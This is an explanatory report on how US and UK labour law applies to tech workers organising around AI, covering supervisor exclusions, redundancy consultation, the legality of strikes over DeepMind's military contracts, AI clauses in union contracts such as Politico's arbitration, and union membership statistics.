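US law settles part of the argument that held up Wikimedia's British staff. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors and defines them by their powers, not their job titles. A supervisor is someone who can use independent judgement to, for example, hire, dismiss, promote, discipline or assign work to other employees, or to effectively recommend such decisions. The Board also excludes managers who shape company policy and staff who handle confidential labor relations work.

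An employer can still argue that a "tech lead" is a supervisor. A lead who only passes on tasks that someone else has chosen can probably vote, but one who decides who does what, and answers for the results, may not be able to. The Act also generally doesn't protect supervisors if their employer dismisses them for supporting a union. Britain's procedure took longer at Wikimedia, but it gave managers a chance of being included.

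American employers can also delay the process by contesting the unit before the election and objecting to the result afterwards. If they still lose, they can refuse to bargain, which forces the union to bring a case that may end up in federal court.

Vacancies on the Board make such delays worse. The Board needs three members to decide cases, and it fell below that number in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a member. The Senate restored the quorum in December 2025 by confirming two new members. Another member's term was due to end in late August 2026, which would leave the Board without a quorum again unless the Senate confirmed someone else.

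The Board's regional offices can hold elections even when the Board in Washington lacks a quorum. The lack of a quorum matters most when an employer appeals, because the Board then can't give a final ruling. Wikimedia's staff avoided this problem, and the Board certified their union and closed the case. Workers at a company that fought the result could win by just as large a margin and still wait years for their first negotiation.

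## What must an employer bargain over, and what have AI clauses achieved?

If the unions win statutory recognition at DeepMind, Google will have to negotiate with them over pay, hours and holidays. Courts read that list fairly strictly. According to Oxford University Press' *Additional chapter* on trade unions, the list includes rostering, as the pilots' union BALPA established against the airline Jet2 in 2017, but not pensions. By the same reasoning, a tech union could probably bargain over when engineers are on call, but not over which AI tools they use.

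When the CAC imposes a method of bargaining, the law also requires the employer to consult the union about training, as *Statutory Recognition* explains. A union could use these consultations to ask for retraining before AI changes people's jobs, though the employer would not have to agree.

Employers and unions can agree to bargain over anything else, either in a voluntary agreement or even after the CAC has ordered recognition. Rockstar's management, for example, had agreed to talks on redundancies and to consultation on generative AI before its staff voted the deal down.

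Even if Google made a promise about military work, the union might not be able to enforce it. British courts presume that a collective agreement does not legally bind the union and the employer unless it says so in writing. Terms on pay or hours usually become enforceable because they become part of each worker's contract, but a promise not to build weapons is harder to incorporate that way. DeepMind's organisers would therefore need wording that lets a court enforce the promise. Otherwise Google could break it and face only protests or a strike.

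### Consultation before redundancies

British employers have a separate duty to consult, whether or not they recognise a union, when they propose 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days. An employer that recognises a union for the affected employees must consult that union; otherwise, the employees can elect representatives. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies, according to the government's *Factsheet* on collective redundancy.

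The employer must try to reach agreement on ways to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number or soften their consequences. It must also notify the government, and failing to do so can be a criminal offence. These duties apply whatever the reason for the cuts, whether a company is replacing 100 software testers with AI or has lost its biggest customer.

If an employer doesn't consult properly, an employment tribunal can order it to pay each affected employee a "protective award". The maximum doubled from 90 to 180 days' pay on 6 April 2026, according to the government's guide *Your Redundancy Protections*. *ERA reforms in depth collective redundancies*, a guide by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the pay used in the calculation is not capped. The maximum for an engineer on £100,000 a year is therefore about £49,000, and a company that ignored the duty for 100 such engineers could owe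 nearly £5 million. Tribunals consider how serious the failure was, so an employer that made some effort may pay much less.

A company can currently avoid the duty by spreading its cuts across many sites, with fewer than 20 redundancies at each site. The government plans to close this gap in 2027 by also counting redundancies across the whole organisation. It has proposed a threshold between 250 and 1,000, according to Withers' *The UK government consults on new collective consultation obligations*. If the threshold were 1,000, Meta could propose dismissing almost a fifth of its 5,000 UK staff without reaching it, although the existing test would still apply at each site.

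Consultation gives staff time, information and some influence over who leaves and on what terms. But this duty to consult begins only when the employer proposes redundancies, by which time it may already have bought an AI system and reorganised the work around it. An employer that has consulted properly can still make the cuts.

### Could DeepMind's staff strike over military contracts?

Workers can lawfully strike over more subjects than the CAC can make an employer discuss. A union that calls a strike normally has legal protection only if it is acting in a trade dispute. It must also follow the rules on ballots and notice, as the Local Government Association's *Law and trade disputes* explains. If it doesn't, the employer can ask a court to stop the strike and can sue the union for damages.

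The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain subjects. These include terms and conditions, dismissals, the allocation of work, the duties of a job and union recognition, but not the employer's choice of customers. A dispute can concern events abroad only if its outcome is likely to affect the workers in Britain in one of the listed ways. The Pentagon's location would therefore not in itself rule out a trade dispute, but the organisers would have to show that theirs was mainly about their own work.

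A union failed a similar test in 1983. Telephone engineers had refused to connect Mercury, a new private competitor, to British Telecom's network. Their union said they feared for their jobs, but it also opposed the government's plans to open up and privatise the industry. The Court of Appeal considered why the dispute existed, not just the event that set it off. XpertHR's *Industrial action* reports that the court examined the union's letters and documents and concluded that the union probably could not show that fear of redundancy was the main reason.

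DeepMind's organisers have said publicly for more than a year that they want to keep Google's AI away from armed forces. If they called a strike to cancel the Pentagon agreement, Google could quote those statements in court and would probably win an injunction. A strike for the right to refuse military projects would have a better chance in court, because it would concern job duties. Google might argue that this demand was a cover for the wider campaign, but an engineer who doesn't want to help build a targeting system has a real disagreement with Google about their own work.

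The table shows how both sets of rules apply to the organisers' demands. The answers on strikes are predictions, since no British court has ruled on a dispute like this one.

| Demand | Must Google negotiate after statutory recognition? | Could a strike over it be lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| End military contracts | No | Probably not |
| Restore the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance | No | Probably not |
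| Create an independent ethics body | No | Probably not |
| Tell staff more about how customers use the AI | No | Doubtful |
| Let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds | No | Probably |
| Give assurances about layoffs | No, but it must consult on 20 or more redundancies at one site | Yes |

The law gives the organisers the least help with their most important demands. Some of them have discussed "research strikes", but these would not avoid the problem, because deliberately holding back work on Gemini is also industrial action. Anyone who did so without a lawful ballot could be dismissed.

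### What American employers must discuss

In the US, the National Labor Relations Act obliges employers to negotiate with a recognised union over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. An employer may refuse to discuss other lawful topics, known as "permissive" subjects, and a union may not hold up a contract by insisting on them.

*Organized Labor Is Key to Governing Big Tech* (Paslaski, 2024) applies this distinction to technology companies. Paslaski writes that Meta's employees probably couldn't force the company to negotiate over how it uses the data of everyone on Facebook, but they could demand privacy for themselves at work. If so, Meta would have had to bargain with a recognised union over tracking its American employees' keystrokes. Google's military sales look much more like a permissive subject. Paslaski sees an advantage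 in the Alphabet Workers Union's decision not to seek certification, because the union can campaign on any subject, though Alphabet doesn't have to negotiate on any of them.

Layoffs are harder to classify, and two Supreme Court decisions provide most of the guidance. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its unionised maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. The Court ruled that the company should have bargained first, because it had not changed its basic operation and had hired the contractor to save on labour costs, which a union might have offered another way to reduce.

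In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home over a fee dispute and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over the decision. The company had closed part of its business for reasons that had little to do with its workers' pay or conditions, so negotiating with them was unlikely to solve the problem.

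Suppose a company with a recognised union replaces its support staff with a chatbot that answers the same questions. The service stays much the same and the company saves on wages. This resembles *Fibreboard*, so the company probably has to bargain before it decides. If the company instead stops offering support and moves the money into a new product, the case is closer to *First National Maintenance*.

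Many AI layoffs fall between these examples. When Jack Dorsey cut Block's staff, he said that a much smaller team could "do more and do it better". A union's lawyer could stress the smaller team, which saves on wages, while the company's lawyer could stress the better product, which suggests a change in the business. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centres also wants both to save on wages and to change its business. In a later case, an employer claimed that new technology had made its cinema projectionists unnecessary, but a federal appeals court agreed with the union that the aim was to cut labour costs. The employer had dismissed them years after installing the equipment, which made its explanation hard to believe.

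The National Labor Relations Board has not ruled on a layoff caused by AI. Some unions have withdrawn cases because they fear President Trump's appointees would set an unfavourable precedent. The CWA's charges over the Xbox layoffs partly raise this issue, because the union says Microsoft had to bargain over the decision to lay people off. Microsoft has said its games business needed a reset, which would help it argue that the decision concerned the direction of the business.

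An employer that can legally make the decision alone must still bargain over its effects, including severance pay, the order of layoffs, transfers and rights to return. It must do so early enough for the talks to make a difference, but the union has little leverage once the job cuts are settled. The penalty for skipping these talks is also weak. The Board's usual order includes at least two weeks' back pay, while the British maximum is 180 days' pay.

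An employer may also ask the union to accept a "management-rights" clause, which waives the union's right to bargain over certain decisions. Under current law the waiver must be clear and specific, but the Board used a looser test during Trump's first term and could return to it. A union can settle some of this uncertainty in its favour by negotiating an AI clause in advance.

### What AI clauses require

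The NewsGuild, which represents journalists and is part of the CWA, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, its president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios. Some provisions only require the employer to tell the union what it is doing with AI, while others restrict whom it can dismiss.

Notice is the most basic requirement. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas, part of the hospitality union UNITE HERE, negotiated one of the strongest notice clauses in 2018. Harrison (2026) reports in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* that management must give up to six months' notice of new technology, explain what it does and negotiate before introducing it. The clause covers robots, software, apps and AI, whether "labor-replacing" or "labor-transforming." UNITE HERE says about two-thirds of its members now have technology rights in their contracts.

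Testers at Microsoft's ZeniMax reached a weaker agreement in December 2023. ZeniMax must notify the union where AI "may impact the work of union members" and bargain over those impacts if the union asks, according to CODE-CWA's *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA Collective Bargaining Yields First-of-its-Kind Tentative Agreement with Microsoft*. Axios later described the agreement as requiring AI to support workers and not replace them. The union's announcement is more cautious, saying that ZeniMax committed to uses of AI that "augment human ingenuity" and mentioning no ban on layoffs. The members ratified their full contract in 2025.

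The agreement also lists six principles, under which AI at work must be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent and accountable. These closely match the principles Microsoft already publishes for its own AI, so the company probably found them easy to accept. They matter more in a contract because the union can bring a complaint if the company ignores them, but the two sides could easily disagree about what words like "fair" mean.

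Other agreements give workers a voice without requiring the employer to bargain. Nurses at the University of California won a "central role in evaluating and implementing" new technology, including AI, according to Davis Vanguard's *UC Workers Secure Higher Wages and Improved Healthcare in New Contract* (2025). MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports that the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente has also agreed with a group of unions to include workers' views in its decisions about AI.

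Consultation can give workers very little. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected a union's proposed wording on AI. It keeps the university's right to use AI "in its sole discretion" and lets the union raise concerns at a joint committee. Non-union employees can usually raise concerns with a manager too, so the main gain is a regular meeting where someone has to hear them.

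A few contracts restrict replacement directly. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University states that "No Union-represented positions shall be eliminated through layoffs" as a direct result of generative AI (quoted in American Federation of Teachers, 2026). Because the clause covers only layoffs that result directly from AI, an employer can attribute a layoff to its budget instead. The union then has to prove that AI was the cause, which is difficult even for researchers with payroll data. A ban on layoffs also does not stop an employer from leaving a post empty when someone retires.

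The Las Vegas contracts also require the employer to pay for retraining. Any new jobs the technology creates stay in the bargaining unit, so a hotel can't give the work to non-union staff. A worker whose job disappears therefore has a realistic chance of moving into the one that replaces it, but only if new jobs appear and the worker can learn to do them. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Aramayo asked Congress to help fund retraining through centres that unions and employers run together.

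Severance clauses compensate workers for layoffs rather than prohibiting them. The contract at Politico, the political news company, requires higher severance pay if a layoff is AI-related, according to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. This makes it more expensive to replace people with AI, but also gives the company a reason to attribute the layoff to something else. The Las Vegas contracts combine severance with recall rights.

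Limits on monitoring tend to govern how the employer uses the information. In one of UNITE HERE's examples, delivery drivers at a large technology company turned a monitoring system into a safety programme, with coaching and joint reviews of routes and workloads replacing disciplinary action. This protection is more precise than ZeniMax's principle that AI should be "private and secure", which doesn't establish whether a manager can count keystrokes.

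Software engineers are unlikely to have such protection. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed American workers and found that those with less formal education were more likely to report that a contract protected them from these practices. It also found a substantial gap between where these tools may be most common and where unions are negotiating over them.

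### The University of California's tech workers

The largest group of American tech workers with a union contract works for the University of California, a public university. On 21 May 2026 about 2,100 of its IT employees applied to join University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE), which already represented more than 6,000 of their colleagues. Together they make a bargaining unit of 8,400, the largest tech union in the country, according to *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (Belasco, 2026). They applied by showing majority support and petitioning California's public employment board, according to UPTE's *2,100 UC tech workers launch the largest tech organizing drive*, though some reports describe a vote. That board oversees the university's labour relations, so federal bargaining rules don't apply.

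The newcomers include programmers, database administrators and systems analysts. Belasco, an analyst at the university's Los Angeles campus and one of the organisers, writes that 65% of respondents to a workplace survey had been asked to do extra work because of staff shortages. Only 22% felt secure in their jobs. Staff worried that the university would use AI to fill the vacancies.

They joined a contract that UPTE had already negotiated for 2025 to 2028. Before it lays anyone off, the university must go through an "Alternatives to Layoffs" process, which includes a right to vacant positions, according to UPTE's *Learn more about our contract with the University of California*. Merchant (2026) writes in *They just formed the biggest tech worker union in the US* that the university has to offer the employee the first vacancy they are qualified for. People who still lose their jobs have preferential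 rehiring rights at every campus. Layoffs go by seniority, and the university can't replace employees with contractors, according to UPTE's *Join the TECH UNION at UC*.

The guarantee appears to be a real improvement on an earlier contract for the university's healthcare professionals. That contract, University of California's *HX Article 13 Layoff and Reduction in Time*, stated only that the university "may attempt" to avoid a layoff by such means, so it could decide not to try. Petcoff reports in *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* that members gave the new layoff protections as one reason for joining.

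It is less clear what the contract does about AI. Belasco and Merchant both write that it lets the union bargain over new AI tools, but UPTE's summary of the main gains does not mention AI. UPTE (2024) had proposed stronger rules on reclassifying jobs, to cover cases in which "a machine or AI technology" replaces someone's work. The summary lists improvements to reclassification but does not say whether they include this change. The right to bargain may come from a less prominent clause, or from the general duty to negotiate over working conditions.

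The layoff protections may be more useful than an AI clause because they apply whatever the cause of the layoff. A database administrator has the same right to the next suitable vacancy whether the university replaced the job with AI, moved it elsewhere or ran out of money. The ban on replacing employees with contractors might also apply if the university bought an AI agent from an outside company to do someone's job, although the university could argue that software is not a contractor.

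### The Politico arbitration

Politico's journalists have tested an AI clause more thoroughly than any tech workers have. Their union, the PEN Guild, ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also have human oversight and meet Politico's ethical standards, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

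Politico then launched two products without notifying the union. One published live AI summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate prominently on its homepage. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited the journalists' work. No editor checked the output of either product before publication. According to TokenRing's syndicated article *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025), the report builder invented lobbying causes for a nonexistent "Basket Weavers Guild" and wrote that *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling overturned in 2022, was still law.

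The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and when management didn't resolve them, the dispute went to arbitration. In American union contracts, this usually means that an independent person whom both sides accept makes a binding decision. TokenRing reports that Politico defended the report builder as the work of its engineering teams, which the newsroom's contract did not cover. The company also argued for a narrow meaning of "newsgathering".

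On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union on both products. He found it "difficult to imagine a more literal example of newsgathering" than capturing a live feed to summarise and publish it. He accepted that AI was faster, but found that, as Politico had used it, it could not match people for accuracy and accountability. Politico had also failed to correct the errors in the live summaries, although its own standards required it to.

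The two sides then negotiated a remedy, and in 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. Most of the public detail comes from the union, but Axios also reports that management dismantled the tools.

The ruling was a substantial victory for about 250 journalists, but it came more than 15 months after the first grievances, long after the live summaries had served their purpose. An employer that expects a similar delay may decide to launch a product first and argue later. But Politico had to abandon a product it had built and sold to subscribers, which should make its managers more careful about giving notice.

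Politico had written its own ethical standards, as Google had in 2018, but the union got Politico's into a contract and an arbitrator enforced them. DeepMind's organisers want something similar for the weapons pledge. The journalists had two advantages: an article's accuracy affects its named author's reputation, and their employer had agreed to negotiate about it.

UNITE HERE also reports successes in Las Vegas. When casinos installed automated drink dispensers, cocktail servers kept records of the bartending work they were still doing. Harrison writes that they won the largest arbitration awards in the union's history, which made the machines a bad investment. Hotel housekeepers complained about an app that assigned one room at a time, sending them back and forth with heavy carts. They collected their own data and won back the right to plan their rounds. Harrison's article relies on a report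 the union published, so it may leave out cases the union lost.

Other disputes are less advanced. Unions at the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and the Kansas City Star filed grievances against McClatchy, which owns the papers, over a tool that rewrites reporters' stories in several formats. At ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, journalists went on strike for 24 hours after more than two years of talks without a contract. They wanted the contract to ban AI-related layoffs.

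### Can a contract keep up with AI?

The Reuters Institute quotes Tony Winton, an official of the News Media Guild, which represents staff at the Associated Press, on how hard it is to write rules for AI. "It's like nailing Jell-O to the wall," he said. As soon as the union has settled something, "the technology changes again". The union's contract with the agency already protects staff from displacement by AI. Deciding which other uses to allow is harder, and members want to reopen that discussion.

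UNITE HERE calls its approach "bargaining to bargain". The union negotiated a procedure that applies to any new technology and stopped trying to write a rule for each device. A 2018 clause that required talks about any new software could cover an AI agent that nobody had imagined at the time. The Politico clause worked similarly because it described a tool's effects on people's jobs and didn't name products.

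This deals well with the complaint that contracts go out of date, but not with employers' other complaint, about delay. A six-month wait would be harder for a software company than for a hotel, so the 60-day notice period in Politico's contract may be a more realistic model for tech. A union could also agree to let employers run small trials immediately and require notice only for tools that affect many jobs.

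A procedure also leaves the outcome open. The union has to negotiate again each time the employer proposes a new tool, and it may be weaker by then. A fixed promise, such as the right to the first suitable vacancy, protects workers even if the union has lost members. The Las Vegas contracts combine the two by requiring talks about each new technology and guaranteeing severance and recall rights if the talks don't save the job.

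### Do the clauses save jobs?

Unions have won AI clauses and sometimes enforced them. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief from the Economic Policy Institute, a pro-union think tank, lists protection against job displacement among the safeguards unions have secured. But the existence of a clause is not evidence that it saved anyone's job. None of the union representatives who spoke to the Reuters Institute knew of a member whom AI had replaced. The clauses may have prevented replacement, or employers may not have tried it yet.

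Researchers could learn more by comparing similar workplaces that adopt the same AI tools, some with clauses and some without. They would need to track total jobs as well as layoffs, because an employer that can't dismiss people may stop replacing those who leave. If a clause saves jobs, the covered workplaces should keep more of them over several years. If both groups lose the same number, but people in the covered group leave with more money or return sooner, the clause has helped the people who lost their jobs without preventing the losses.

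The comparison would be imperfect because unions tend to win the best clauses where they are strong and the employer is doing well, and such employers might have kept more staff anyway. An employer could also move new work to a non-union site, so that the covered workplace kept its jobs while the company as a whole employed fewer people.

The University of California could provide a useful test of the new layoff protections. From late 2025 until spring 2026, more than 6,000 of its tech workers had them, while about 2,100 colleagues in similar jobs did not. The university's records could show whether it laid off fewer people in the first group, and how many of those facing layoff moved into a vacancy. The comparison would cover only a few months, and the two groups differ in seniority and job title, but they had the same employer and budget problems.

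At Microsoft, the evidence would come from the recall rights that Blizzard's staff won in September. If Microsoft reopens jobs it cut and has to offer them to the people it dismissed, the clause will have restored some jobs. If it never reopens those jobs, the contract will mainly provide severance pay.

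## How many tech workers are organised, and how much pressure can they apply?

The contracts at the University of California and Blizzard together cover about 10,000 people. In 2025 about 6.5 million Americans worked in computer and mathematical occupations, the official category for programmers, systems analysts and similar jobs. Even the country's largest tech union is therefore too small to change union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, by much.

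### Is membership growing?

In 2025, 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations belonged to a union, compared with 10.0% of all employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). HR Dive reports that the 2020 figures were around 3.8% and 10.8% respectively. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data from 2023 onwards.

| Year | Employed in computing and mathematics | Union members | Union density | Members plus non-members under a union contract |
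|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,361,000 | 242,000 | 3.8% | 299,000 |
| 2024 | 6,196,000 | 228,000 | 3.7% | 291,000 |
| 2025 | 6,517,000 | 239,000 | 3.7% | 285,000 |

Unions gained 11,000 members in these occupations in 2025, but employment grew by 321,000, so the share of workers who are union members stayed the same. Unions lost 14,000 members in 2024. The wider group in the last column shrank in both years.

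Changes this small may not be real. The survey asks its union questions in only a quarter of the roughly 60,000 households it samples each month, and the 2025 average leaves out October, when a government shutdown stopped it. The figures could fail to show a modest rise, but they provide no evidence of a surge before 2026.

Union leaders can point to growth elsewhere. IFPTE's *Department for Professional Employees Reports Union Membership and Density Among Professionals Grew* says nearly 170,000 American professionals joined unions in 2025. The Bureau's table puts the increase at 160,000, including only 11,000 in computing.

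Union membership across the whole private sector is 5.9%, so the figure of just under 6% that Bansal, citing Emily Mazo, gives for private-sector tech workers probably doesn't describe tech in particular. The true rate at tech companies may be below 3.7%, because that occupational figure includes programmers who work for governments and public universities, where unions are much stronger. In professional and technical services, an industry that includes many software firms, union membership is 1.3%.

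The proportion of UK employees in a union rose from 22.0% in 2024 to 22.4% in 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026). The TUC calls this the largest annual rise in membership since current records began in 1995. But the department's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2024* (2025) shows that the proportion was also 22.4% in 2023, so the 2025 rise only reversed a fall to a record low.

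Little of the British growth can have come from tech. Most of the new members were men in the public sector. Membership among men in the private sector, who make up much of the tech workforce, grew by only 11,000 across all industries.

The closest British category to tech is information and communication, which also includes broadcasters and telephone companies. In 1995, 25.5% of its employees belonged to a union. That share was no higher in 2025, when only two industries were above their 1995 levels. The department does not list information and communication among the industries where the share rose in 2025, though the list may be incomplete.

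Neither UTAW nor Prospect appears to publish a count of its tech members, which makes their accounts of growth hard to check. Prospect's 160,000 members work in many industries. In *Meet the workers taking on big tech*, Blakeley describes UTAW as still small. A UTAW organiser told her that unionising the industry was "a 20-year project".

### Why more campaigns have not raised density

News reports often put petitions, union drives and contracts side by side, although the people involved have very different rights.

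| Group | Example | Number | What they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition signers | Google's job-security petition | More than 4,500 | No right to bargain, and many may not be union members |
| People joining an unrecognised union | DeepMind staff reportedly seeking to join the CWU in April 2025 | About 300 | Advice and individual representation |
| Workers in a newly recognised unit | Wikimedia's US staff | 213 eligible voters | An employer that must bargain |
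| Workers under a contract | University of California IT staff | 8,400 | Terms the union can enforce |

These numbers can't be added together, because one person may sign a petition, join a union and later work under a contract. A worker can also have a union contract without being a member, as about 46,000 Americans in computing did in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts anyone who reports belonging to a union as a member, whether or not the employer recognises the union, so an engineer in the Alphabet Workers Union raises union density without having a contract.

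Unions would need about 65,000 more members to raise density in American computing by one percentage point. If everyone who signed Google's petition joined a union, density would rise by only 0.07 points. The 2,100 staff who joined the University of California's union in 2026 add about 0.03 points. Unions could win a campaign every week for a year without visibly changing the national figure.

Unions lose members as well as gain them. When Microsoft laid off more than 400 unionised Xbox workers, it offset the gains from nearly two votes the size of Wikimedia's. Company sales can also eliminate a union, as some organisers interviewed for a 2025 study found. A buyer that acquires a company's assets and treats its staff as new hires may not have to recognise their union.

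The latest union density figures are for 2025, so they predate UTAW's drive at Meta, the DeepMind vote and the Wikimedia election, which all took place in 2026. Clarissa Redwine, who spent years trying to unionise tech companies, says in Blanc's *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026) that organising reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025. She sees it reviving now, mostly over AI. The flat density figures are consistent with that low point, but they are too early to show whether organising has since revived.

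### What leads tech workers to organise

*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent account of tech organisers' motives. It draws on interviews of about 90 minutes each with 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces. They included engineers, customer support staff, warehouse workers and union officials.

Workers often formed unions in response to layoffs and sackings. At one company, managers dismissed a popular employee who had criticised their decisions, and the staff formed a union to get fairer disciplinary procedures. When mass layoffs followed, the union negotiated better severance pay.

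Low pay was another reason to organise. One customer support worker said many people in such jobs earned $30,000 a year. A contractor earned about a third as much as an employee who sat opposite and worked on the same project. Many organisers also wanted a say in company decisions, and some wanted to stop their work from contributing to war, policing or climate change.

The study can explain what motivated these people but not how common their motives are. Everyone interviewed had already become an organiser, and the researchers found many of them through activist groups. They did not interview colleagues who had heard the same arguments and declined. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and they acknowledge this may have shaped their views.

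Ethical protests seem to lead to ordinary union activity. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) used regression analysis to show that social activism at a tech company made labour activism more likely there six months to a year later. They attribute this to protests building trust among participants and bringing them into conflict with management. Some companies may simply have had more rebellious staff from the start, but the pattern fits Google, where campaigns over military contracts and harassment came before the Alphabet Workers Union.

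There is experimental evidence that fear of losing a job can draw people towards a union, and also that it can frighten them away. Golin and Rauh, economists at Zurich and Cambridge, surveyed around 4,300 US workers and gave some of them information about the risk that automation posed to their jobs. The information made people say they were more likely to join a union, mostly among those who had underestimated their risk. It did not make people more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

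*Labor Market Tightness and Union Activity* (Pezold, Jäger and Nüß, 2023) found that American workers supported union activity more when they believed that jobs were plentiful, though the effect was small even for a change as large as the difference between a recession and a boom. A worker who can easily find another job has less to fear from an employer's retaliation, so layoffs across the industry should make people a little less willing to organise.

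The two findings are compatible, because AI may make a union's protection more attractive to a programmer while the weak job market makes it riskier to ask for. One organiser described this conflict to Sum and colleagues, saying that a second round of layoffs made everyone afraid that their name "would be added to the next list".

Using AI at work seems to affect people's views differently from fearing for their jobs. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Those who used generative AI became more positive about it and did not come to see their own jobs as more at risk. In a later survey, *What is Work For?* (2026), workers who reported more exposure to AI in their jobs also viewed its wider effects more favourably. But among its 1,493 British respondents, those who expected AI to harm jobs in their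 industry were more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged".

Neither of these studies measured support for unions, and none of the four looked specifically at tech workers. They suggest that organisers will find it easier to recruit people over a particular threat, such as Meta's plan to shrink its teams, than over AI in general. But it is much easier to say you might join a union than to join one. More than nine in ten respondents to the AFL-CIO's polling supported most of its proposed rules on AI, according to St. Paul Union Advocate's *Poll shows workers trust unions to deliver AI guardrails* (2026), but only one American worker in ten belongs to a union.

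### Have layoffs and AI weakened tech workers?

Redwine and JS Tan, another former organiser, have written *Against Tech Oligarchy*, a book about the movement. Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026) describes the book as an attempt to explain why the movement's victories so rarely led to lasting power. Their explanation begins with the job market. Tan says that when engineers could easily leave, employers offered them perks, freedom and some respect for their political values.

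That changed once interest rates rose in 2022. Tan also thinks many employers were tired of employee activism and used layoffs to "reset the balance of power". He points out that they cut diversity staff, AI ethics teams and content moderators. The motive is hard to prove, because a company trying to save money might also start with teams that bring in no revenue.

Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) attributes much of tech workers' recent loss of power to AI. The UTAW organiser told Blakeley that workers who expect AI to replace them are less likely to fight for better pay. This can happen even if AI can't do their jobs. The union therefore asks employers to show it the AI that is supposedly doing the work, and he said no employer had ever done so. He also thinks the technology doesn't work, which is hard to maintain now that AI writes so much of the code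 at leading laboratories. Asking for proof is still sensible, because AI may not be the reason for a particular layoff.

Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from DeepMind, is more hopeful. She told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT "need continuous maintenance" and that their makers could not withstand a strike. The employees Steinhorn interviewed said DeepMind's personnel managers worry a great deal about people leaving. The technology also changes so quickly that a replacement might still be learning about one model when the next arrives.

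Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, argues that ordinary programmers could gain bargaining power too. Companies have cut junior jobs and kept senior engineers to fix the faulty code that AI produces. If nobody trains the next generation, these senior engineers become harder to replace and could demand a say in how newcomers learn.

Scarcity does not automatically give workers collective power, though, because a researcher whom every laboratory wants to hire can get a large pay rise alone. Google may find that raising pay for a few hundred such people costs less than giving up a military contract. The organisers need researchers to use their bargaining power for a shared demand, even though each could do well by negotiating alone.

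### A researcher, an engineer and a contractor

Workers can apply more pressure if their employer would quickly notice their absence and struggle to replace them. A DeepMind researcher is very hard to replace, but customers would notice nothing on the first day of a strike because Gemini would keep answering questions. The damage would come months later, if a new model was late or worse than a rival's.

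Engineers at Meta are in a weaker position. The company's layoffs in May 2026 suggest it can manage without many of them. Someone developing a new Instagram feature could strike for weeks without affecting advertising revenue. A strike by the engineers who keep the advertising system running, or repair it at night, would have a much more immediate effect. Even they might have little influence if they were all in London and colleagues in California could take over.

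When contractors who rate AI answers or moderate posts walk out, the work may pile up within hours, but the client can often send it to another supplier. Sum and colleagues interviewed a data analyst whose job had become labelling data for the AI meant to automate it. Hundreds of people in India who did the same labelling lost their jobs once the company thought the AI had learned enough.

Moderators can also lose their jobs just when a union is about to succeed. UTAW's organiser told Blakeley that most of TikTok's trust and safety staff in London had joined the union. A week before the official ballot, he said, TikTok announced that it would make almost all of them redundant and move the work abroad. He believes it did so to avoid dealing with the union. Whatever TikTok's motive, the case shows that a union with majority support can still have little power if the employer can move the jobs.

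### Strikes

Tan and Redwine's main example of a strike is the one at the New York Times. Its Tech Guild, which represents the staff who run the paper's website and apps, walked out on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election. Election night brings some of the heaviest traffic of the year, so a fault then would have been very embarrassing. Participation was high and support grew on the picket line. But nothing major broke, and the members went back to work a week later without an agreement.

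Tan thinks this failure reveals a general problem. Factory production stops when the workers leave, but software can keep running and earning money. Many tech workers are also building future products, so a company loses little immediately if they stop. He and Redwine therefore doubt the usual method of recruiting a majority quietly and saving open conflict for the contract talks. They want small groups to confront management over particular grievances first, to find out which teams have influence. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) also calls for organising that goes beyond labour law and everyday workplace issues.

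It seems clear that the Times strike did not cause the disruption the guild had planned on, but it may not have been a complete failure. The following month, the guild and the company agreed on a first contract, with pay rises and protection against dismissal without good reason. The timing alone doesn't show whether the strike persuaded the company to settle or the talks were already close to an agreement.

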